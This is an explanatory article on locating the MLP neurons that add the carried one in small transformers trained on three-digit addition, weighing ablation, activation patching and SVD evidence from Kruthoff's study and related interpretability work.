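# Finding the MLP neurons that carry out one step of a learned algorithm

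## Neurons, ablation and singular value decomposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, using its weights and internal activity as evidence. Training sets the weights without anyone specifying the method they implement, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Addition is a convenient test case because people already know an algorithm for it, the column method with carrying that children learn at school. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small networks on three-digit sums and concluded that they follow this algorithm, with the last block adding the carried one.

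The remaining question is which units inside the block perform the carry. Kruthoff used three methods relevant to this question. The first switches units off and checks which sums go wrong. The second uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to group units by their input weights. The third compares the errors after a removal with the errors that a missing carry would cause.

### The MLP and its neurons

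A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in a row of tokens (in Kruthoff's case single digits and a few symbols) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice: attention brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of the MLP. With a constant term on the output left out, it is

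$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, a vector with $d$ entries. Multiplying it by the input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and adding the biases $b$ gives $m$ numbers, the pre-activations. The function $f$ acts on each pre-activation separately. In Kruthoff's networks it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the $m$ results back into a vector with $d$ entries, which the network adds to the residual stream.

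A neuron is one of the $m$ hidden units. Neuron $i$ owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, call it $r_i$, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, call it $w_i$. It reads from the residual stream by taking the dot product of $x$ with $r_i$, and it writes to the stream by adding a multiple of $w_i$. Since a matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, the whole MLP comes apart neuron by neuron:

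$$a_i = f(r_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, w_i$$

The neuron's activation, $a_i$, changes with the input, while the direction $w_i$ stays fixed, so the neuron can only write more or less of the same vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) popularised this view, with $r_i$ as a "key" that matches certain inputs and $w_i$ as the "value" stored under it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same sum to study arithmetic in language models.

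Llama models have a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes the dot product of the input $x$ with two vectors, $g_i$ and $r_i$, applies SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to the first, and multiplies the results. The neuron's activation is therefore $a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(r_i \cdot x)$. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) works with this form. The MLP's output is still a sum of one term per neuron.

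The function $f$ distinguishes neurons from other sets of directions because it acts on each hidden number separately. Without $f$, the two matrices could be combined into one, and the $m$ hidden numbers could be mixed in any invertible way without changing what the MLP computes. A single neuron can still have several roles. Barez and colleagues define a *polysemantic* neuron as one that responds strongly to several distinct concepts and affects the output through each of them, and they report that such neurons are common.

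### What counts as a step

To add 47 and 38 by the school method, we first add the digits in each column, which gives 7 + 8 = 15 and 4 + 3 = 7. Next we work out where a carry belongs. The units sum is at least ten, so the tens column should receive a one. Finally, we add that one to the 7 to get 8, so the answer is 85.

Kruthoff splits the middle part in two, which gives four steps: add the digits, check whether each column sum reaches ten, determine which columns receive a carry, and add the carried 1. The extra step matters for sums like 47 + 58, where checking each column alone would miss a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, but the carry from the units column brings the total to ten and sends another carry to the hundreds.

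An algorithmic step is a part of the computation that has its own input and result and can fail while the other steps work. For example, a network that does everything right except add the carried one answers 75 to 47 + 38, but still gets 42 + 33 right, which needs no carry. A network that had lost the ability to add digits within a column would make different mistakes. Few tasks that language models perform have steps whose failures are this easy to tell apart.

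Column sums and carry decisions combine digits from different positions, so they need attention heads. An MLP could add the carried one, because that step can happen at a single position once earlier parts of the network have delivered the column sum and the carry decision.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a neuron means running the network with $a_i$ replaced by some other value and seeing what the network then gets wrong. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces $a_i$ with 0, mean ablation with the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation with the neuron's activation on another input, drawn at random. If the replacement is $c$, the MLP's output changes by $(c - a_i)\,w_i$.

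Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different errors for the same neuron. Suppose that, at the position of the tens digit, a neuron has activation 2 when a carry should come in and 0 otherwise, and that at activation 2 its $w_i$ raises the tens digit of the answer by one. Zero ablation removes this push, so 47 + 38 becomes 75, while sums without carries stay correct. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so the mean activation is 0.9. Mean ablation therefore gives every sum a bit less than half the push, including sums that should get none. Resample ablation adds the full push at random, in 45% of cases. Only zero ablation produces the errors expected from a missing carry, and only because this neuron's activation is 0 when there is no carry. A neuron that is active when there is no carry would behave differently.

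Zeroing neurons can give a very different result from replacing their activations with values from other inputs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, that is a success. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their own averages by only 0.12, so $c - a_i$ in the formula above is large when $c$ is zero and tiny when $c$ comes from another question. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it had to do with any particular capital.

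Li and Janson point out that replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It can delete information the network needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but it can also cause "spoofing", where later parts of the network receive a value that points to a different input or fits no input at all. For comparison, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a sentence-completion task in the small language model GPT-2, for the median attention head or MLP block, this constant did only 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 18% of that of resampling and 33% of that of mean ablation. These results are for whole components and the proportions may be different for neurons, but they are a good reason not to treat the size of a performance drop as a measure of a unit's importance.

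Activation patching replaces the activation with the one the network has on a *chosen* contrasting input. For carrying, 42 + 33 is a good contrast to 47 + 38 because the tens digits and the final units digit are the same, and the answers, 75 and 85, differ only by the carried one. Copying the activations of the suspected carry neurons from 42 + 33 into a run on 47 + 38 should lower the answer to 75. Copying in the other direction should produce an unwanted carry and the answer 85. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend such pairs because they hold most of the input fixed, so that a change in the output has to do with the difference between the two inputs. The result covers only that difference.

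### Singular value decomposition

Ablation needs a list of neurons to try. With 128 neurons, the size of the MLP in Kruthoff's main network, testing each one alone is easy, but there are $2^{128}$ possible groups. SVD offers a way to propose groups from the weights. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{\text{in}} = U \Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

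Each piece pairs an input direction $v_k$, with $d$ entries, with an output direction $u_k$, with $m$ entries. All the $v_k$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. Applied to a residual stream vector, the sum becomes

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_k$ is present in $x$, scales the result by $\sigma_k$, and spreads it over the neurons in the proportions given by $u_k$. Entry $i$ of $u_k$, the $k$-th column of $U$, is the coordinate of neuron $i$ along axis $k$. The leading axis is the one with the largest singular value.

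In a toy example with three neurons and a two-entry residual stream, the first entry of $x$ is positive when a carry should come in and negative when it shouldn't, and the second entry holds something unrelated. The neurons' reading vectors are $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The leading input direction is then $(1, 0)$, with singular value $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, and the neurons' coordinates along the leading axis are 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The third neuron doesn't read the carry signal, and the first two read it with opposite signs. With ReLU and no biases, the first is therefore active when there is a carry and the second when there is none.

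Kruthoff applied this to the input weights of the final MLP (called "pre-activation weights" in that paper) and associated the leading axis with carrying. The decomposition doesn't guarantee that meaning, because it is computed from the weights alone, without any addition problems.

Some papers swap the two sides of the decomposition. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) multiplies the matrix by vectors from the other side, so its $U$ holds the input directions. It also decomposes a matrix from an attention head, where the singular vectors on both sides are directions in the residual stream and their coordinates don't correspond to neurons. *Beyond Components* (2025) covers MLPs and includes the biases in the matrix by appending a constant entry to the input, whereas plain SVD of $W_{\text{in}}$ ignores $b$.

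### Necessary, sufficient and specific sets

"These neurons are responsible for carrying" can mean at least three things. The set may be *necessary*: remove it and carrying fails. It may be *sufficient*: remove all the other neurons in the layer and carrying still works. Or it may be *specific*: remove it and the other steps, such as adding the digits in a column, go on as before. Barez and colleagues turn each into a score. If $M$ is the network's performance on the step, for instance its accuracy on digits that should receive a carry, then

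$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{set removed})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only the set kept})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Specificity is the size of the effect on the target step divided by that size plus the sizes of the effects on a list of control tasks. If removing a set of neurons lowers accuracy from 1 to 0 on sums with carries and doesn't change accuracy on sums without carries, specificity is 1. If accuracy on sums without carries also falls, from 1 to 0.5, specificity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

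A set of neurons can score differently on necessity and sufficiency. Feucht and colleagues removed 28 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept those 28 and removed the rest of the layer, accuracy was 86%. That gives a necessity of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.91 for the task as a whole. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how the gap can become much wider. If either of two neurons can add the carried one without the other (an OR gate), each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time finds neither. If the carry takes both neurons (an AND gate), each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Trained networks do contain backups like those in the OR case. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for small neuron sets behind 16 predictions of a language model. With 20 neurons per set,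 14 of the 16 sets passed the paper's test for reproducing the prediction when kept, but removing the set cut the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases.

A positive result also does not show that the set is the only one with that effect, a point that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes about patching in particular. Yavuz tested this by trying all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons whose patched activations changed a model's answer to a two-step question. In Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 7 of the 8 questions where the full 12 did.

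A set of neurons can score well on necessity and sufficiency just by being large. If the step happens in one layer, the whole layer is both necessary and sufficient for it. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for a comparison with random sets of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) builds this comparison into its measure of necessity by subtracting the damage done by removing a random set of equal size and composition. It also tests specificity, across six tasks (one of them addition) and five language models. Sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks mostly passed the necessity test, but with one of the two selection methods, removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. For sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A set can therefore be necessary for addition only because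 it is necessary for nearly everything, and sets of neurons seem less prone to this than sets of larger components.

The three methods don't address these claims equally. Ablating a set of neurons tests whether it is necessary for the step. Ablating the rest of the layer instead tests whether the set is sufficient, and ablating the set while scoring the other steps separately tests whether it is specific to this one. Ablation is limited by its use of whole neurons as units. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* that zeroing an activation removes the neuron's entire term, so a neuron that serves two steps is lost to both.

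SVD of the input weights establishes none of the three. It shows which neurons read similar things from the residual stream, but not what they write or whether the network depends on that output. It is useful for choosing a set of neurons to ablate.

Correlating the ablated network's errors with a reference pattern gives evidence about both necessity and specificity. The reference pattern is the accuracy a network would have if it did everything except add the carried one, which is low on digits that should receive a carry and high on all others. If ablating a set of neurons disrupts both carrying and column addition, the result will match this pattern poorly, even if the set is necessary for carrying. The method can't establish sufficiency when the ablation leaves the rest of the layer running, because the other neurons may also contribute to carrying.

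## Removing neurons from an addition network until it stops carrying

Kruthoff built a dataset of all 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is below 1,000 and trained the main networks on 30% of it. Each digit is its own token, as is the plus sign, so a problem such as 147 + 238 takes up seven tokens. Three equals signs follow, and the network outputs the hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer at those three positions. It outputs all three digits at once because every position can attend to every other position (an encoder-only design).

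The main network has two layers. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and each layer has two attention heads and an MLP with 128 ReLU neurons. Kruthoff trained six copies starting from different random weights, and all six reached perfect accuracy. One-layer networks didn't, so the analysis of carrying focuses on the two-layer ones.

Kruthoff sorts the sums into five types by where they carry: nowhere, into the hundreds only, into the tens only, or into both, which can happen in two ways. Either the tens and units columns both reach ten on their own, or the tens digits add up to nine and the carry from the units brings them to ten. The units digit never receives a carry, so it provides a built-in comparison.

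### Removing the whole final MLP

The first experiment zeroes all 128 neurons of the second layer's MLP. The table gives each digit's accuracy afterwards, averaged over the six runs. Digits that should receive a carry are in bold, with their corrected accuracy (the accuracy after adding one to the network's digit) in brackets.

| Carry goes into | Example | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
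| nothing | 142 + 235 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| hundreds | 152 + 264 | **0.14** (0.86) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| tens | 147 + 238 | 0.89 | **0.10** (0.90) | 0.99 |
| both, separately | 157 + 268 | **0.14** (0.86) | **0.01** (0.99) | 0.99 |
| both, through a nine | 147 + 258 | **0.12** (0.88) | **0.00** (1.00) | 0.99 |

Accuracy stays at 0.89 or above on digits that need no carry but falls to 0.14 or below on digits that need one. For each bold digit, the accuracy and the corrected accuracy add up to 1.00, so the network's wrong answers for these digits are one too low. For example, it typically gives 395 for 147 + 258 instead of 405.

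An off-by-one error doesn't always come from a failed carry. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and found that its remaining mistakes were almost always off by one. They point out that a wrong carry would explain this, but so would a small error in how the network represents digits, because it arranges them in order on a circle, where a slight slip lands on a neighbouring digit. Kruthoff's result is harder to explain as a slip, because slips should go in both directions and affect all digits about equally. In Kruthoff's experiment, the digits that should receive a carry are wrong at least 86% of the time, and the errors are always one too low, while the other digits are wrong at most 11% of the time.

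Removing an attention head in the same layer causes the opposite mistake. In each run, Kruthoff found that one head mattered more than the other and called it the decision head. With that head zeroed, the model still got every digit that needed a carry right. But on sums without any carry, accuracy fell to 0.52 for the hundreds and 0.31 for the tens, and the wrong digits were one too high. The results varied between runs, with a spread of about 0.38. Still, the two ablations are good evidence that the layer's attention determines where a carry goes and its MLP adds it.

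As well as adding ones, the MLP must prevent some unneeded carries, because without it one in ten hundreds digits on no-carry sums comes out one too high. Kruthoff also compared the network's internal vectors for sums with the same answer digit, before and after the MLP. The spread of their similarities shrank to 0.42 of its earlier size at the hundreds position, 0.13 at the tens and 0.28 at the units. Kruthoff takes this as a sign of carrying, since sums that reach the same digit with and without a carry should end up with similar vectors. But the units digit never gets a carry, and the spread shrank more there than at the hundreds position, so some of the effect must come from something else, such as turning different digit pairs with the same sum into one answer.

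The clean result in the table also depends on the training settings. Removing the whole MLP isolated carrying in only one of six networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With 1,024 neurons in the MLP, the removal hurt all kinds of digits in most runs. In a network trained on three-digit sums plus 100 six-digit ones, it had roughly the reverse effect. Accuracy fell on all sums except those with carries in the first three positions, and Kruthoff concluded that this MLP corrects the sums *without* carries. A three-layer network mostly behaved like the two-layer ones, but when the tens digits added up to nine and a carry came in, it still got the tens digit right 99% of the time, so another part of the network must handle that case.

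### Selecting neurons by their activation

Where removing the whole MLP does too much damage, Kruthoff looks for a smaller set to remove. The selection rule is short: zero the neurons with $z_i > z_{\text{NC}}$, where $z$ is a neuron's activation, NC stands for sums without a carry, and $i$ is "any" of the types with one. The natural way to carry it out is:

1. Run the network on many sums of each type and record the activation of every neuron in the final MLP.
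2. Reduce these to one number per neuron and type of sum. Each neuron then has one value for no-carry sums and four for the types with carries.
3. List the neurons whose value is higher with a carry than without.
4. Zero all the listed neurons together and score the five types of sum again.

The paper doesn't define how $z$ combines many sums and three output positions (presumably as an average), or say whether "any" means at least one of the four carry types or each of them. The rule also sets no minimum difference, so it selects a neuron that averages 0.51 with a carry and 0.50 without, as well as one that is active only when a carry comes in. And because the rule uses only activations, it ignores what the neuron writes.

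These details affect how many neurons we should expect on the list. Suppose a neuron's five averages have nothing to do with carrying and come in random order. If at least one of the four carry averages has to be higher than the no-carry average, the neuron gets onto the list with probability 80%, because the no-carry average is the highest of the five one time in five. If all four have to be higher, the probability is 20%. Real averages aren't independent in this way, because the carry types resemble each other, but the calculation shows that a long list isn't by itself evidence that the layer specialises in carrying.

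Kruthoff's lists are long:

| Network | Neurons in the MLP | Neurons zeroed (approx.) | Share | Accuracy on digits that need a carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main two-layer network | 128 | 86 | 67% | 0 |
| Trained on 10% of the sums | 128 | 64 | 50% | 0.57 |
| Wider MLP | 512 | 282 | 55% | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Widest MLP | 1,024 | 650 | 63% | not given |
| Decoder-only | 128 | 92 | 72% | 0.00 to 0.27 |
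| Four-digit sums | 128 | 94 | 73% | not given |

The decoder-only network produces its answer one digit at a time, as language models do. Wherever Kruthoff gives the accuracy for digits that need no carry, it stays at or very near 1. In the main network, all digits that need a carry are wrong, all others are right, and adding one corrects every error. Kruthoff also compared the vectors after the MLP for sums with the same answer digit. These were all nearly the same in the intact network, but when the 86 neurons were removed, they fell into two groups, sums with a carry and sums without.

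The results are less clear in the other networks. In the 512-neuron network, on sums where both columns reach ten by themselves, the tens digit was right in 23% of cases and exactly one too low in 67%. The remaining 10% had errors that a missing carry doesn't explain. In the runs with only 10% of the training data, zeroing half the layer still left 57% of the carries in place, a necessity score of 0.43 if the intact network makes no errors. Evidently, the other neurons or other parts of the network can do much of the carrying in those runs.

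The "specific" neurons for carrying make up 50 to 73% of the layer, so they are not a small dedicated group. The results support a much weaker claim than the phrase "carry neurons" suggests: one can split the layer in two and remove one part, usually the larger, without hurting the digits that need no carry.

In two networks trained with the same settings, the list grew from about 86 neurons in a layer of 128 to about 650 in a layer of 1,024, almost in proportion to the width. If carrying took a fixed number of neurons, the wider layer should also have needed about 86, or 8% of its neurons. Perhaps training spreads the step over whatever neurons are available. Or perhaps the rule selects a similar share of any layer, and many of the neurons on the list contribute little. A simple test would be to put neurons back a few at a time and see how short the list can get before carrying returns,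 but Kruthoff doesn't report one.

### Random sets and sufficiency

Kruthoff also doesn't compare any of these lists with a random set of the same size. With a list this long, a random set could do much of the same damage. If just three neurons did all the carrying in the main network, a random set of 86 of the 128 neurons would include all three 30% of the time. With ten such neurons, the probability of including them all drops to 1.6%, but the random set would still contain 6.7 of them on average. A fair control would therefore need many random sets, to show how often removing them stops the network from carrying and how often it leaves everything else working.

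In the main network, removing *all* 128 neurons still leaves accuracy at 0.89 or better on digits that need no carry, so almost any subset might spare them too. That makes sparing them weaker evidence for the selection rule than it looks. A stricter test is to use networks where removing the whole MLP hurts every kind of digit, such as some of those trained on 10% of the sums. In those networks, removing the list of about 64 neurons spared the other digits completely. These runs are the best evidence that the rule finds something specific, although removal also damaged carrying least in them.

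The size of the lists also makes it hard to choose a random control. Li and Subramani draw theirs from the neurons outside the set under test, so that the two don't overlap. That is impossible with 86 of 128 neurons, because only 42 remain. With 64 of 128, the only such control is the other half of the layer, and removing that half is also the sufficiency test for the first half.

Random controls are more informative when the set is small, because removing a large share of units at random can also lower performance. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five chosen attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its arithmetic performance by about 60%, while zeroing five random heads had no clear effect. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama zeroed a random half of the hidden units inside the attention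 heads of the language model Mistral 7B, and its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48%. These are attention units in a far bigger model, so we can't apply that figure to Kruthoff's MLP, but the result shows that we can't assume removing a random half of a network's units has no effect.

A sufficiency test for the main network would keep the 86 neurons and zero the other 42. Kruthoff doesn't report this test for any network, but the decoder-only results hint at what might happen, because they cover removing the whole MLP and removing only the 92 listed neurons. On sums with a carry into the tens only, the tens digit was right 28% of the time without the MLP and 16% without the 92 neurons. On sums with no carry, it was right 92% of the time without the MLP and 100% without the 92. Keeping the other 36 neurons therefore lowered accuracy on sums with that carry and raised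 it on sums with no carry. A likely explanation is that some of the 36 push the answer towards the digit without a carry. If so, keeping only the 92 should produce some unneeded carries, and those neurons would not be enough to get the digit right in every sum.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both kinds of test, with controls, on a language model with the same design as GPT-2 small. The units are MLP neurons and their counterparts in attention heads. Removing the 13 units that a prediction typically depended on changed the predicted word, while removing 13 random units did not. Keeping eight well-chosen units at the position in question and setting all the others there to zero was enough to produce the same word. Keeping eight random units instead never produced it in 115 predictions.

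Two of Oskin's checks would be useful for carrying as well. The first is to keep more and more units and confirm that performance rises, because a sufficiency test can't distinguish a good set from a bad one if keeping more units doesn't help. The second is to check that the sample is large enough. In 28 predictions, a set of units that Oskin had traced back through the network preserved the answer 54% of the time, compared with 32% for a set of the same size chosen by a simple ranking. In 150 predictions, the simple ranking did better, 65% to 60%. Kruthoff has plenty of sums to test on but only six main networks, and the result with 86 neurons comes from one of them.

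### Zeroing as an imitation of a sum without a carry

Even with a good control, there would be a question about what zeroing does to these particular neurons. Let $S$ be the list, $x$ the input to the MLP on a sum with a carry, and $x'$ the input on a similar sum without one. Zeroing the list, and replacing its activations with those from the other sum, change the MLP's output by

$$-\sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\,w_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)\,w_i$$

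If the neurons are inactive on sums without a carry, so that $a_i(x') = 0$, the two are identical. Kruthoff's rule tends to select such neurons, and ReLU produces many exact zeros. The ablated network may be in nearly the same state as an intact network working on a sum without a carry. That would explain why the errors are so clean and why the digits that need no carry hardly change.

The main conclusion still holds under this reading, since resetting these neurons can only work if the difference between carrying and not carrying reaches the answer through them. But the reading weakens the claim that the listed neurons do the adding. If we take every neuron whose activation rises when a carry comes in and set it back to its no-carry value, we should expect the no-carry answer from any layer that passes this information on, whether or not the layer does the arithmetic. Kruthoff's network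 does at least leave little room for the arithmetic to happen later, because only a normalisation step and the final conversion into digit scores come after this MLP.

The list can also include neurons that have nothing to do with carrying. The sum of two random digits averages 12.7 when it is ten or more and 6 when it is less than ten. A neuron that responds to large digits will therefore tend to be more active on sums with carries, and the rule will select it. Comparing matched sums such as 47 + 38 and 42 + 33 reduces this problem, though their units digits still have to differ.

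Satariyan and colleagues measured how much matching can matter. They replaced their network's internal state on one multiplication with its state on another that had a different carry, and checked whether the digit changed accordingly. It did in 85 to 95% of cases when the two problems had the same or nearly the same column sum. When they used the average state of all problems with the other carry, it did in about 10%, roughly the rate expected from giving the same digit every time. Because they replaced whole residual stream vectors, their result doesn't show how many of Kruthoff's neurons were included by accident. But Kruthoff's rule does seem to rest on unmatched averages of this kind.

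As Satariyan and colleagues note for their own experiment, if the two problems are matched to have the same column sum, a successful replacement can't show whether the state holds the carry or the finished digit. A mismatched pair would distinguish these possibilities for Kruthoff's neurons. One could copy their activations at the tens position from 12 + 13, which has no carry and a tens digit of 2, into 47 + 38. If the neurons hold only the carry, the tens digit should change from 8 to 7. If they hold the finished digit, it should become 2.

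### Choosing the replacement value

Kruthoff replaced activations only with zero. A neuron's activation can be split into its average and its variation around that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. This split helps show when another replacement would give a different result. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the variation, and resampling keeps the average but replaces the variation with that of another input.

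If the average is $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared change in the activation is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

By this measure, resampling a neuron thus always changes it twice as much as mean ablation, and zeroing changes it more than resampling whenever the average is larger than the standard deviation. For a neuron with activation 2 in the 45% of cases with a carry and 0 otherwise, the values are 1.80 for zeroing, 0.99 for mean ablation and 1.98 for resampling. Zeroing and resampling change this neuron about equally, although they cause quite different errors. For the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B, the change from zeroing is over two hundred times as large as the change from resampling. The formula describes a single neuron and can't predict accuracy, which depends on how the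 change affects the rest of the network.

The random removals by Pochinkov and colleagues are consistent with this. Most of their attention units vary symmetrically around zero, so $\mu$ is close to 0 and zeroing should resemble mean ablation. With half the units removed, Mistral's accuracy was 48% with zeros, 50% with means and only 18 to 27% with resampling, probably in part because the resampled values came from random or machine-generated text. Replacing each activation with its most common value did best, at 51%. But with 90% of the units removed from RoBERTa, another language model, zeroing did less damage than using the mean or the most common value.

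ReLU neurons are different because their activations can't be negative. Any neuron that is ever active has a mean above zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation always differ for it. If a neuron is silent in most sums and active only when a carry comes in, its most common value is zero, which is an argument for Kruthoff's choice of zero ablation. The argument doesn't apply to neurons that are always active and only slightly more active with a carry, and the rule selects those too.

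In language models, the choice of replacement value often changes the size of an ablation's effect more than the conclusion. Zeroing the five heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* lowered arithmetic performance by 60%, and mean ablation lowered it by 55%. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. Zeroing, mean ablation and swapping in values from another input all ranked the first layer's MLP highest, but gave different effect sizes.

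There are exceptions. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation hardly distinguished two groups of attention heads, because removing either one lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for important attention heads in GPT-2 small by removing one at a time, a method that scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with means. For random replacements, the paper sensibly draws each head's value once and uses it in both of the states it compares, so that the difference between them doesn't come from the draw.

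Mean ablation of Kruthoff's 86 neurons would probably give a messier table of errors than zeroing. It would leave part of their usual effect in place, and whether that changes a digit depends on how close the network was to giving another answer. Activations from matched sums without a carry would be a better replacement. If they produced the same errors as zeros, zeroing would amount to imitating a sum without a carry. If zeros caused more errors, the neurons must also affect sums with no carry.

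## Reading carry neurons from the weights

The selection rule in the last section uses only activations. Kruthoff also looked for carry neurons in the weights by applying SVD to the input weights of the final MLP. The coordinates that SVD gives the neurons may not reliably identify carry neurons, because they can change without changing what the network computes.

### Plotting the neurons

The procedure has four steps:

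1. Decompose the input weights into $\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$.
2. Plot each neuron as a point. Its horizontal position is its coordinate on the leading axis, and its vertical position is its coordinate on the next one.
3. Run the network on 20,000 sums and sort the activations by type of sum and output digit. Five types and three digits give 15 plots.
4. In each plot, show only the neurons that are most active for that combination, and colour them red if they are active and blue if they aren't.

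Kruthoff shows the most active half of the layer's neurons for each network, 64 of 128 for the main network and 256 of 512 for the larger one.

In the 512-neuron network, the neurons on the right are mostly active at digits that need a carry, and those on the left are more active at digits that don't. In the main network, it is a cluster on the *left* that becomes active when a digit needs a carry. The switch has no meaning, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary:

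$$\sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^{\top} = \sigma_1\, (-u_1)(-v_1)^{\top}$$

Software may return $v_1$ with either sign, and flipping the sign mirrors the plot. To compare networks, one can fix the sign with data, for instance by choosing the sign that makes $v_1 \cdot x$ larger on average when a carry comes in.

Kruthoff concludes that the leading axis represents carrying, and that a neuron's value along it determines how important the neuron is for that step. The second claim is harder to accept. If importance grows towards the carry side, the neurons at the opposite end are the least important, even though they respond to the same direction just as strongly, with the opposite sign. They become inactive when a carry comes in, which can also change the answer, for example if such a neuron normally promotes the digit without the carry. Ranking neurons by the absolute value of the coordinate would include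 them, but the activation rule leaves them out because it only lists neurons that are more active with a carry. The two methods can therefore disagree about these neurons even when both work as intended.

### How labelled sums give the axis a meaning

The decomposition itself uses no sums, so the analyst links the axis to carrying in steps 3 and 4, where they already know which digits need a carry and look at which neurons are active.

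Sorting by both type and digit makes this a better test than just comparing sums with and without carries. A digit receives a carry in 6 of the 15 combinations. The axis might instead show whether the digits *in the same column* add up to ten or more, but this differs from receiving a carry in 9 of the 15. For example, in 147 + 238, the units column adds up to more than ten but receives no carry, while the tens column adds up to 7 and receives one. If the plots follow the carry in all 15 cases, the axis can't simply represent column sums of ten or more.

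Kruthoff reports that they do, except in one sentence about the 512-neuron network. There, for sums with a carry into the tens only, Kruthoff places the activity at the tens digit on the left, though that digit does need a carry. This is probably a slip, since Kruthoff presents the case as the expected result.

Readers have to judge the pattern by eye, because the plots have no scales and the paper gives no number for how well the axis separates the two cases. It would be easy to compute one. Let $\delta$ be the average MLP input for digits that need a carry minus the average for digits that don't. The carry then changes the neurons' average pre-activations by $W_{\text{in}}\,\delta$, and the leading axis accounts for this share of the squared change:

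$$\frac{\sigma_1^2\,(v_1 \cdot \delta)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(v_k \cdot \delta)^2}$$

The share lies between 0% and 100% and doesn't depend on the sign of the singular vectors. For a 128 by 128 matrix of random weights, it would average about 3%. A share near 100% would mean nearly all of what the layer reads about carrying comes through the leading axis. A share of 10% would mean most of it comes through other axes, even if the coloured plots still looked lopsided.

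Every matrix has a leading axis, even a random one, so a comparison with shuffled weights would also be useful. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used this control in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, where they grouped the neurons of image classifiers by the strength of their connections. Their score is lower when a network splits more cleanly into groups. On pictures of clothing, networks trained with a penalty on squared weights scored 9.47 on average, and networks trained without one scored 9.88. After the weights were shuffled within each layer, the scores were 9.19 and 10.08. The networks trained with the penalty were less cleanly divided than their shuffled copies, so their low score came from the mix of large and small weights rather than from how training had arranged them. Kruthoff trained most networks with weight decay, which also shrinks weights, and reports no shuffled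 control.

### The original method and its absolute values

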